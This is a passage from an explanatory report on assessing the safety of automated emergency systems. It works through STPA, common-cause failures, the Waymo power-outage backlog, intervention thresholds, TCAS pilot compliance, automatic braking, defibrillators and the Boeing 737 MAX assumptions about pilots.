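The main results, however, are survey answers from people who had just trained in the method. They gave their own views, not their agencies', and did not try STPA on a full certification project. Thomas and Van Houdt also cite a more direct comparison from 2017, in which separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft's system for avoiding other traffic. The functional hazard assessment did not cover five of nine kinds of unsafe coordination between controllers. In the other four, it missed 55% of the hazardous scenarios that STPA had identified. Coordination matters for the engine assistant because it shares its controls with a pilot. But the 55% counts only scenarios that STPA found, so it doesn't measure what STPA missed.

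Good results also depend on skill. Thomas and Van Houdt advise including a facilitator on every project, who typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. L3Harris, an aerospace company, reported finding relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques, but had difficulty training people without expert instructors. The FAA lacks enough experienced staff and specific criteria for reviewing submissions based on STPA.

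Manufacturers may also have little reason to submit an STPA. Several participants observed that a company could face a longer certification if a new method exposes new weaknesses, so it may prefer not to tell the regulator. An assessor should therefore ask directly whether anyone has carried out an STPA and request the full list of findings.

STPA doesn't replace the other methods, because a list of unsafe commands gives no failure rate to compare with a severity limit. The helicopter maker Bell combined it with standard assessments in 2022 and planned to add the new findings to the existing documents, but its team found that some of the unsafe behaviours STPA had identified would not fit into a functional hazard assessment. The assessor needs somewhere else to record such findings, or the final decision may overlook them.

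### What passes between the machine and the pilot

An assistant can command the right action and still communicate it badly. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes examining each point at which a person and an autonomous system exchange information. The analyst diagrams what each one does, marks the exchanges, lists the ways each exchange could fail, and traces each failure to its causes and effects.

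They suggest six questions about a machine's output. The right-hand column applies these questions to a version of the engine assistant that uses a learned component to recognise overheating.

| Property | Question | Possible failure in the engine assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | It recognises overheating well in cruise but poorly in a climb |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | It reacts late on older engines |
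| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | Identical readings lead to a warning on one flight and none on the next |
| Stability | Can a small change in input cause a large change in output? | A reading near the limit repeatedly starts and cancels the countdown |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | The warning looks the same whether the sensors agree or conflict |
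| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the intended conditions? | Strong vibration suddenly makes its output useless |

The paper also covers whether the person will use the output as the designer intended. Its worked example is an invented AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which to land aircraft. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. If the recommendations are too hard to understand in the time available, a controller may start ignoring them or accept them without understanding them. These are opposite errors, and a remedy for one may make the other worse.

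If the engine assistant's countdown keeps starting and stopping, the pilot could learn to cancel every countdown by reflex, including a justified one. One remedy is hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for starting and stopping. The countdown might start at the temperature limit but stop only once the reading has fallen 20 degrees below it.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate their approach but do not test whether analysts who use it find more failures. They present it as an addition to established safety methods. It seems most useful as a checklist for learned components, whose errors may not resemble those of a broken part.

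### When one event defeats several protections

The fault tree above multiplied probabilities, which is correct only if the causes are independent. In an emergency they often are not. Suppose a duct carrying hot air bursts beside the left engine. The heat could damage both the engine and the wires from its temperature sensors, so the assistant would get bad readings from a damaged engine. The burst would also trigger other alerts, which would distract the pilot from the assistant's countdown and make its mistakes harder to notice.

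Something close to this was possible on the A220. If one engine's air ducting leaks, the aircraft should automatically isolate the opposite engine from the leak. The FAA found that in certain large leaks, such as a duct burst at one location, the engine's electronic controller would not send the information needed to do this, which could lead to both engines failing. The FAA first required instructions for the crew to isolate the other engine by hand, so the protection depended on people who would already be dealing with the leak. A later directive kept those instructions and added a software update.

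Suppose the engine assistant has two channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and either can shut down the engine. Each fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1/100 × 1/100 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. Shared causes of failure can make that rate much higher.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from events that defeat both. The channels then fail together on 1 demand in 1,000, and each fails separately on 9 in 1,000:

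0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081, or about 1 demand in 925.

The pair is nearly 11 times more likely to fail than it would be if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel exposed to the same shared events would reduce the chance of failure only to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction would reduce it to about 1 in 1,700 with just two channels. Engineers might achieve that by running the wires along different routes or giving the channels different kinds of sensor.

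The shared fraction is usually hard to know, so an assessor should try a range of values. If it is 1%, the two channels fail together on about 1 demand in 5,000, and if it is 20%, on about 1 in 480. The assessor should have little confidence in a claim that holds only at the low end of that range.

Learned components can fail together for less visible reasons. Two models with different designs may make the same mistake if developers trained both on flight records that contain no burst ducts. Running them on separate computers and power supplies would not prevent this. The assessor should count the pilot as one of the protections and check every pair of protections for shared training data, software, requirements, maintenance staff and physical location.

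### One event, many vehicles

A common cause can also affect a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions or in the middle of them, forcing other cars to swerve.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. The outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

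Waymo's driving software uses learned components, but the bottleneck the company describes was in answering its cars' requests for checks. A rule-based car that made the same requests could have been stuck in the same queue. Waymo also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but we can't calculate a success rate without the number of failed or delayed crossings.

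The power cut may also have disconnected cars from their remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) discusses this risk and reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo's account does not mention the networks. This matters because extra staff can shorten a queue but cannot help a car that has no connection.

An invented fleet shows why average demand is a poor guide to staffing. Suppose 200 cars each call for help once every ten hours, and each call takes 45 seconds. That makes 20 calls an hour, or 15 minutes of work for one person, so ten remote operators look more than sufficient. Then a power cut makes all 200 cars call at once:

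200 × 45 seconds ÷ 10 operators = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes to clear the queue.

The average car waits about seven minutes for an answer, and the last ten wait more than 14 minutes. Doubling the staff would halve these waits, but answering every car immediately would take 200 operators.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each car calls only once. Suppose each car reaches another dark signal three minutes after an operator releases it, and calls again. Ten operators can answer about 13 calls a minute, so only about 40 cars would be moving at any time, while ten were on a call and 150 were waiting. This would last until the power came back. If the cars asked for help at only one signal in ten, the same operators could keep up. They would start to fall behind at about one signal in five, so a modest change in how often the cars ask can determine whether the streets are blocked.

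Waymo plans to address this by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, a change also reported in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The update should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. An assessor would want to know how often those checks had corrected a car's decision. Little is lost if they almost never did, but if they sometimes prevented a collision, the update may replace blocked roads with a worse danger. Another option is to let an operator approve a group of similar crossings at once, though a single mistake would then affect every car in the group.

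Aircraft can face the same problem. A batch of contaminated fuel could cause both engines to overheat on several aeroplanes that filled up at the same airport. A software update with a wrong temperature limit could give every engine assistant in the fleet the same fault overnight. Failure rates per flight hour can hide such events because they spread a cluster of failures over years of uneventful flying. The assessor should therefore list fleet-wide events separately and check what happens if every vehicle needs its fallback or a remote operator at once.

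### Which worst cases are credible

Severity classes depend on the worst credible effect, so someone has to decide what "credible" means. It is safer to grade the effect first and estimate its probability afterwards than to drop a case because it sounds unlikely. A dropped case never receives a severity class, so no limit applies to it and nobody has to support the guess that it was rare.

The size of the fleet should also affect the judgment. If a combination of events has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per flight hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would encounter it about three times a year.

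When events can occur together, the assessor should estimate the probability of the second event given that the first has happened. Suppose false sensor readings and overheating each occur once in 100,000 flight hours. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 10 billion hours, which is well below the limit for a catastrophic failure. But if every overheating event involves an engine fire, and such a fire causes false readings one time in 20, they coincide once in 2 million hours, which is 5,000 times more often and far above the limit.

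Some common reasons for excluding a case are weak. "It has never happened" means little for a new system or a rare emergency. "It would take an unusual sequence" is also doubtful, since the A220's engines shut down after an ordinary sequence of a thrust increase, a throttle reduction and a landing. "The pilot would notice" may be true, but it is a claim about the operator that needs its own evidence.

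A better reason for excluding a case is that something prevents it and someone can check that it does. If the plugs for the left and right sensors have different shapes, an inspector can try to swap them and confirm that they don't fit. If the only protection is an instruction for mechanics to be careful, the case should stay on the list. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend analysis teams from several disciplines, with members who can accept discovering gaps in their own knowledge. For the engine assistant, the team should include a mechanic and a pilot who didn't help design it.

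The opposite mistake is to count every imaginable scenario. One participant in the STPA trial complained that, with traditional methods based on probability, "we can 'what if' everything into oblivion". If assessors accept every coincidence as credible, they will find a catastrophic worst case for almost any emergency system, and the result won't help anyone choose between designs. Assessors have to exclude some scenarios, but they should record why they excluded each one and what would make them reconsider it.

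An assessor who has dismissed a worst case should reconsider it as the system's use grows. Waymo says it set up its confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. In the invented example, ten operators could clear simultaneous calls from 20 cars in 90 seconds. An assessor might reasonably have dismissed a citywide power cut when the fleet was that size, but should have reconsidered when it reached 200.

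## Weighing needless action against failure to act

An analysis of worst cases shows how much harm the engine assistant could do by acting needlessly or by failing to act. Its developers can usually reduce one danger only by increasing the other. If they lower the temperature at which it stops an engine, it will catch more overheating engines but also stop more healthy ones. To choose that temperature, they have to decide how strong the evidence of overheating should be before the assistant acts.

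### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, given everything the system can measure. Let H be the harm of a needless intervention, and let M be the harm that acting would avoid if the emergency is real. If the system acts, its expected needless harm is (1 − p) × H. If it holds back, the expected harm that it fails to avoid is p × M. Acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H ÷ (H + M).

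Suppose that a needless shutdown does 1 unit of harm and a justified one avoids 20. The assistant should then stop the engine whenever the probability of a fault is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%, so it should stop even an engine that is 95% likely to be healthy. This follows from assuming that a missed intervention is 20 times as bad as a needless one, although it seems reckless.

M is the harm avoided by acting, which can be much less than the harm of the emergency. If the shutdown prevents a fire only half the time, M falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 9.1%. H also varies. Just after take-off, a needless shutdown might do 10 units of harm, which would put the threshold at 33% with M still at 20. If the other engine has already failed, H might be 1,000 and the threshold 98%. A single fixed limit can't suit all these situations.

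Nobody knows H and M exactly. If H could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 and M anywhere from 10 to 40, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.2% to 23%. Suppose H is 1, and two equally credible experts put M at 4 and 36. Expected harm depends on the average value of M, which is 20, so the right threshold is still 4.8%. Averaging the experts' thresholds of 20% and 2.7% would give about 11%, which is too high because it gives too little weight to the possibility of a very bad outcome.

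The rule also needs a reliable value of p. A learned component may output "0.05" for a set of engines when 1% or 20% of them are actually overheating. The assessor should check that, among cases with a given score, the share of real emergencies matches the score. A written rule needs a similar check of how often the readings that trigger it come from an engine that is actually overheating.

Waiting for more data is sometimes better than deciding immediately whether to act. If another five seconds of readings would nearly settle the question and the engine can survive the delay, the assistant should wait. The threshold also doesn't replace the severity limits. A design that causes too many catastrophic shutdowns fails those limits even if it prevents more accidents than it causes.

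### Why most interventions may be needless

An assistant that detects 95% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on only 2% of other flights sounds accurate. Suppose that 10 flights in 10,000 involve a real demand. (This is far more often than in the earlier examples, to keep the numbers readable.)

| | Flights | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Real demand | 10 | 9.5 |
| No demand | 9,990 | 199.8 |
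| Total | 10,000 | 209.3 |

Only 9.5 of the 209.3 interventions, about 4.5%, meet a real demand. Most interventions are false alarms because the base rate, the share of all flights with a real demand, is so low. The 2% false-alarm rate applies to 999 times as many flights as the 95% detection rate.

With H at 1 and M at 20, this assistant does slightly more harm than good. Its justified shutdowns avoid 9.5 × 20 = 190 units of harm, while its needless ones cause 199.8. Even if it detected every real emergency, it would only just break even. If the developers made it more cautious, so that it caught only 80% of real emergencies but raised false alarms on 0.2% of other flights, it would avoid 160 units of harm and cause about 20. An assessor who looked only at missed interventions would not notice that this less sensitive version is clearly better.

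An assistant that responds to rarer emergencies must have a much lower false-alarm rate. If flights last an hour and an engine overheats once in 100,000 hours, an assistant with 95% detection breaks even at about one false alarm in 5,300 flights. An assistant may do good overall because its strongest detections are nearly always right, yet still shut down engines on weak detections that fall below the threshold for justifying a shutdown. The assessor should therefore examine the cases closest to that threshold separately.

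### The risk ratio and its two parts

Suppose that a fleet without the assistant would expect 100 accidents of the relevant kind over its lifetime. With the assistant, 8 of those accidents still happen, and the assistant causes 3 that would not otherwise have happened:

(8 + 3) ÷ 100 = 0.11.

If 100 accidents would happen without an assistant, and with it 8 of those still happen and it causes 3 new ones, the risk ratio is 0.11, a reduction of 89%. In aviation, the 8 are called unresolved accidents and the 3 induced accidents. Another assistant might leave only 1 accident unresolved but induce 10, and its ratio would also be 0.11.

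Separate figures for unresolved and induced accidents are needed to show how differently these two assistants would perform in a safer fleet. Unresolved accidents depend on the number of emergencies, but most induced accidents depend on the number of ordinary flights, when the system may act wrongly. If better engines cut the expected accidents from 100 to 10 over the same number of flights, the first assistant might leave 0.8 unresolved and still cause 3, for a ratio of 0.38. The second would leave 0.1 unresolved and still cause 10, for a ratio of 1.01, so the fleet would be slightly safer without it.

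Unresolved and induced accidents also need different fixes. Better detection reduces unresolved accidents, while a stricter trigger or an independent check on the choice of engine reduces induced ones. Fairness matters too, because the people in an induced accident would have been safe without the system. An assessor might reasonably require the system to prevent more than one death for each death it causes.

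### Collision avoidance and its assumed pilot

Aviation has used this kind of accounting for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If a collision seems imminent, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep to a safe vertical speed. The pilot normally flies the manoeuvre, so the system's success depends on the pilot's response.

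*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS as a set of written if-then rules, so its record is evidence about pilots, not trained models. TCAS projects both flight paths at constant velocity and checks the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance. If both are too small, it simulates a climb and a descent and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the gentlest instruction in that direction that still gives enough separation.

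Each simulation assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates steadily. TCAS chooses an instruction that is just strong enough under that assumption, so it may be too weak if the pilot takes ten seconds. TCAS can then strengthen or reverse the instruction, but with less time left.

The best-known estimates of the benefit of airborne collision avoidance systems (ACAS) assume that pilots comply. The *ACAS Safety Letter* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was written soon after Europe's carriage requirement took effect in 2000. It states that the risk of collision falls by a factor of 25, a risk ratio of 4%, if both aircraft have the equipment and both pilots follow its instructions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters and found a ratio of 1.59% for version 7.1 when both aircraft responded, against 1.61% for version 7.0.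 These simulations measured near mid-air collisions rather than collisions, so their results are not directly comparable with EUROCONTROL's figure.

### How often pilots follow the instructions

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to check how pilots responded to TCAS instructions. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial instructions. They examined the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, but did not score some of these because the radar messages lacked the necessary detail.

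By their stricter method, pilots were correctly following only 38% of the scored instructions after eight seconds. In 34% of cases the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction, and in most of the rest the response was too weak. But this method is harsh, because a pilot can respond exactly as the TCAS design assumes and still fail. A pilot in level flight who waits the assumed five seconds and then accelerates at the assumed rate needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate, which is a tenth of a second too late.

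A more lenient method allows for the reaction time and for the aircraft's limited acceleration. By this method, 55% of responses were correct and 1% were opposite. Many of the responses that the strict method classed as "opposite" came from aircraft that were still leveling off from a fast climb or descent after a TCAS instruction to do so. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the more lenient measure to its safety dashboard for airlines in 2025.

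Compliance with the most demanding instructions is poor even under the gentler method. Eight seconds after an instruction to climb, only about 30% of pilots were following it correctly. Of the 22 aircraft flying level when TCAS issued an instruction to climb, 2 followed it correctly and 15 did not respond. Pilots may ignore an instruction because they can see the other aircraft, but compliance was also poor at high altitude, where Michalski and Drozdowski consider sightings less likely. They did not investigate why compliance was poor.

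Compliance seems to matter for safety, although the evidence is thin. In close encounters, aircraft that followed an instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average of 407 feet of vertical separation (four cases), while those that did the opposite passed with an average of 60 feet (two cases).

Pilots can appear more compliant in experiments, depending on how compliance is measured. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an instruction's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. An assessor should therefore check how a study defined compliance before using its figure for operator credit.

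Base rates may explain some of the reluctance. The radar data contain roughly one instruction per 7,000 flight hours, while Katz and colleagues put the worldwide rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one in 650 million. Even if collisions would be 25 times as common without TCAS, only about one instruction in 3,600 would prevent one. This crude estimate combines European and worldwide figures, but it suggests that almost every instruction will seem unnecessary afterwards. By the threshold rule, following an instruction is still right if a collision is more than about 3,600 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. That is probably true, since a needless manoeuvre usually changes the aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet and gives the controller some extra work.

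### How the ratio changes with compliance

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the headline ratio depends on how the pilots respond. It uses the Lincoln Laboratory figure of 0.016 if both pilots comply, and assumes a ratio of 0.10 if only one does and no effect from TCAS if neither does. The last two columns give the resulting ratio, first if the pilots respond independently and then if they always comply or fail together.

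| Share of instructions followed | Ratio, independent responses | Ratio, pilots fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 55% | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 38% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

If each pilot ignores one instruction in ten, the remaining risk is about two and a half times as high when their responses are independent, and seven times as high when they fail together. Something like joint failure could happen if both pilots see each other's aircraft and trust their own judgment over the instructions.

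The lower rows are probably too pessimistic because they count a weak response as no response, but they also leave out opposite responses, which can be worse than none. The two-pilot figure doesn't cover most real encounters, because only one of the two aircraft received an instruction in 84% of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski recorded.

Pilot compliance also affects the two parts of the ratio differently. The invented system described earlier leaves 8 accidents in 100 unresolved and causes 3. If pilots ignore half of its instructions at random, about 54 accidents remain unresolved and it causes only 1.5, because an instruction that nobody follows can't cause a collision. The ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.56, but an assessor who saw only the induced part might conclude that the system had become safer.

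One remedy is to automate the manoeuvre. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European air traffic research programme, proposes linking TCAS to the autopilot because pilots often don't respond in the way TCAS is designed for. It notes that Airbus has already certified such a link. Automatic ground-collision avoidance also doesn't rely on the pilot to respond. But automation may not solve the whole problem. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, automatic responses made full compliance more common, yet greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Automation also removes a pilot's chance to refuse a bad instruction, so the induced part of the ratio needs closer attention.

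### Building the trade-off into the design

Katz and colleagues report that TCAS has produced many needless alerts as traffic has grown, especially near busy airports, where pilots may be keeping their aircraft apart by sight. Engineers have found this hard to fix because a small change to one rule can change both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

Its successor, ACAS X, makes the trade-off explicit. Its designers assign probabilities to how aircraft move and decide how heavily to weigh collisions against needless alerts. A computer then uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation. This resembles the threshold rule, but it also includes the option of waiting. TCAS uses a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and speed, whereas ACAS X uses a range of possible states, each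 weighted by its likelihood.

Engineers don't write each of ACAS X's alerting rules, but the system doesn't learn its decisions from labelled examples either. Its decisions can only be as good as the assumed probabilities and weights, so an assessor should vary both and see how the alerts change. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists TCAS version 7.1 and the airliner version of ACAS X as the systems that meet Europe's carriage requirement. Other versions, including those for drones, had no approval there when the guide was published.

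### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when sensors such as cameras and radar detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't braked. Its benefit doesn't depend on the driver obeying an instruction, but the driver has little chance to prevent needless braking.

The evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes is fairly good. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported in 2025 that cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. That figure reflects both rule-based and learned components, so we can't tell from it which kind works better.

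Needless braking is harder to measure. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, an article in the US trucking magazine Land Line, reports 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023 that was still active when the article was published. Truckers have also blamed false activations on overpass shadows and on guardrails along bends. The complaints show that the problem exists, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many drivers didn't complain or how far the trucks had travelled. Evidence from heavy trucks also may not apply to cars.

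The US is still debating how much automatic emergency braking should have to do. NHTSA's 2024 standard requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA forecast that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

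Higher speeds make the trade-off worse. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h (31 mph), but 48 metres from 100 km/h (62 mph). To avoid a stationary vehicle, the faster car has to commit to braking from four times as far away, when its sensors have a poorer view and the driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. The industry's main trade group argues that the standard would make cars brake unpredictably, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The group has an interest in making this argument because it has sued to block the standard, but its concern is consistent with these stopping distances.

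On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although Land Line describes the extension as settled. The lawsuit is also unresolved.

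### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator reads a person's heart rhythm through pads on the chest and decides whether a shock would help. Some models deliver the shock themselves, while others tell a bystander to press a button. In 1997, an American Heart Association task force recommended different performance goals for different rhythms:

| Rhythm | Right decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
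| Coarse ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | Shock | More than 90% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | More than 99% |
| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | More than 95% |

The two goals for withholding a shock differ because a needless shock is more harmful to some people than to others. It could cause a fatal rhythm in someone whose heart was beating normally. A person in asystole already has no pulse, so a needless shock does less harm, mainly by interrupting chest compressions.

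A missed shock for fibrillation isn't necessarily final, because the device checks the rhythm again after about two minutes of chest compressions. M is therefore the benefit of a shock now over a shock two minutes later. That benefit is large, since untreated fibrillation kills within minutes, but it is smaller than the value of the person's life. The second check helps justify the seemingly low goal for fibrillation, which allows a 10% miss rate. An engine assistant that gets only one chance to act can't justify that rate in the same way.

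Defibrillators also have a much more favourable base rate, because people attach them only to someone who has collapsed. Suppose bystanders attach them to 1,000 people, of whom 200 are in fibrillation and 800 have fainted but have a normal rhythm. A device that exactly met the goals would give 180 justified shocks and 8 needless ones, so about 96% of its shocks would be needed. If 10 in 10,000 flights really needed an engine shutdown, an engine assistant with the same detection and false-alarm rates would make 9 justified shutdowns and about 100 needless ones.

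## Deciding how far to rely on the operator

The calculations for the engine assistant have so far mostly left out the pilot, who might stop a needless shutdown in time or deal with an overheating engine that the assistant missed. An assessor who claims operator credit for these actions will judge the assistant safer.

Suppose that a fault makes the assistant begin a needless shutdown once in 100,000 flight hours, and that a completed shutdown would be hazardous. If pilots fail to stop 1% of these shutdowns, the rate of completed ones is

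1/100,000 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million flight hours.

If they fail to stop 40%, it is

1/100,000 × 0.4 = 1 in 250,000 flight hours.

If the operator fails 1% of the time, the assistant just meets the limit for a hazardous failure. At 40%, it exceeds the limit by a factor of 40, and the developers would have to make the fault itself 40 times rarer to compensate. A 40% rate isn't an extreme guess, since Michalski and Drozdowski found that, even by their lenient measure, pilots were not correctly following 45% of TCAS instructions after eight seconds.

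An assessor can also give the operator credit without writing down a percentage, by putting a failure in a lower severity class because they expect the operator to prevent the worst outcome. That kind of credit is easier to overlook, and Boeing relied on it for the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing assumed about pilots with how three crews responded when MCAS activated unnecessarily.

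MCAS followed a written rule and had no learned component. It moved the stabiliser when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

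Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would act needlessly, and graded it "major". The grade rested on assumptions that Boeing used for all its models, including these four:

- Pilots will readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
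- Trained crews will follow the procedures they have memorised.

Today's limits allow a major failure to occur about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and they allow a single fault to cause it. If needless MCAS action would be catastrophic without a correct pilot response, then rating it as major depended heavily on the assumptions about pilots, even though the calculation included no percentage for pilot error.

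Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. That sensor would also have triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. The tests therefore measured how pilots react to one clear problem rather than to the several confusing ones that a sensor failure would have caused.

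Three crews later faced the real failure. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the aeroplane was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed the aeroplane by hand for the rest of the flight.

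A different crew took the same aeroplane on its next flight, on 29 October. In about six minutes, the automatic system trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew trimmed it back up, but did not fully counter the last few movements. The aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly countered MCAS's first nose-down trim movement. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aeroplane was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the column. Flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS moved the trim nose-down again, and all 157 people on board died.

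Three flights are too few to establish how often pilots would fail, especially since two of them drew attention because they crashed. They do show that trained crews can respond to the same failure in very different ways, and none of these crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB criticized Boeing's assessment for assuming a correct response without examining everything the pilots would see and hear. It was working from preliminary accident data, and its officials stressed that the report was not an analysis of the pilots' actions.

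The way the stabiliser moved may also have misled the crews. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had memorised a procedure. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and paused when the pilots trimmed against it, so they may have thought they had a different problem.

The case provides no evidence about how trained models fail, but developers could make the same mistake with a learned component. If the engine assistant's developers test the pilot's veto with only a countdown on the screen, they will learn little about how a pilot would use it while also dealing with a fire bell, a vibration warning and a radio call.

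### What regulators have changed

The NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could set off, to require the same of manufacturers for all other US-certified transport aeroplanes, and to notify foreign regulators. It also asked for methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for rules and guidance that incorporate those methods. Finally, it asked the FAA to develop design standards for systems that help pilots see which failure to deal with first, and then to require such systems. The NTSB requested a response within 90 days.

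Progress is clearest on the 737 MAX itself. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the NTSB's chairman had called the FAA's work on MCAS "positive progress". In a summary of its review, the FAA (2022) concluded that no failure of the redesigned system requires exceptional skill or immediate action from the pilots. It found that the largest cause of the crews' excessive workload was the repeated nose-down movements after a single bad reading, and the redesign removed these movements.

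Boeing also tested its new assumptions on four airline crews in a simulator, without telling them which actions to take. Each crew flew at least four of seven failure scenarios, which included a sensor reading 40 degrees too high and a sensor breaking off during take-off. These scenarios started from the failed part, so they were a much better test than moving the stabiliser alone. Four crews are still too few to justify a precise operator credit. Even if 16 out of 16 responses were correct and independent, they would not rule out a failure rate of about 17% at the 95% confidence level. The stronger argument for the redesign is that it requires less of the pilots.

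In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), independent experts accepted the redesign but noted that Boeing still had to give the airspeed-disagreement alert a suitable priority. They wanted pilots to know what to do first when a bad sensor set off several alerts during take-off or landing.

In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Once the regulations required by the Act are in place, the FAA may not certify an aeroplane unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong (FAA, 2021). In 2021, the FAA was starting to review research on response times.

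The FAA (2026) certified the smallest version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, in August 2026, after requiring changes to the flight-control software and alerts. It said the changes addressed the Act and NTSB recommendations, but did not say which recommendations. It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements. By October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash, existing MAX aircraft must have a system that deals with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

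The general method has changed less. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rule on system safety addresses, none of which is among the seven from 2019. One of the four, from 2014, partly overlaps with those seven because it calls for guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology.

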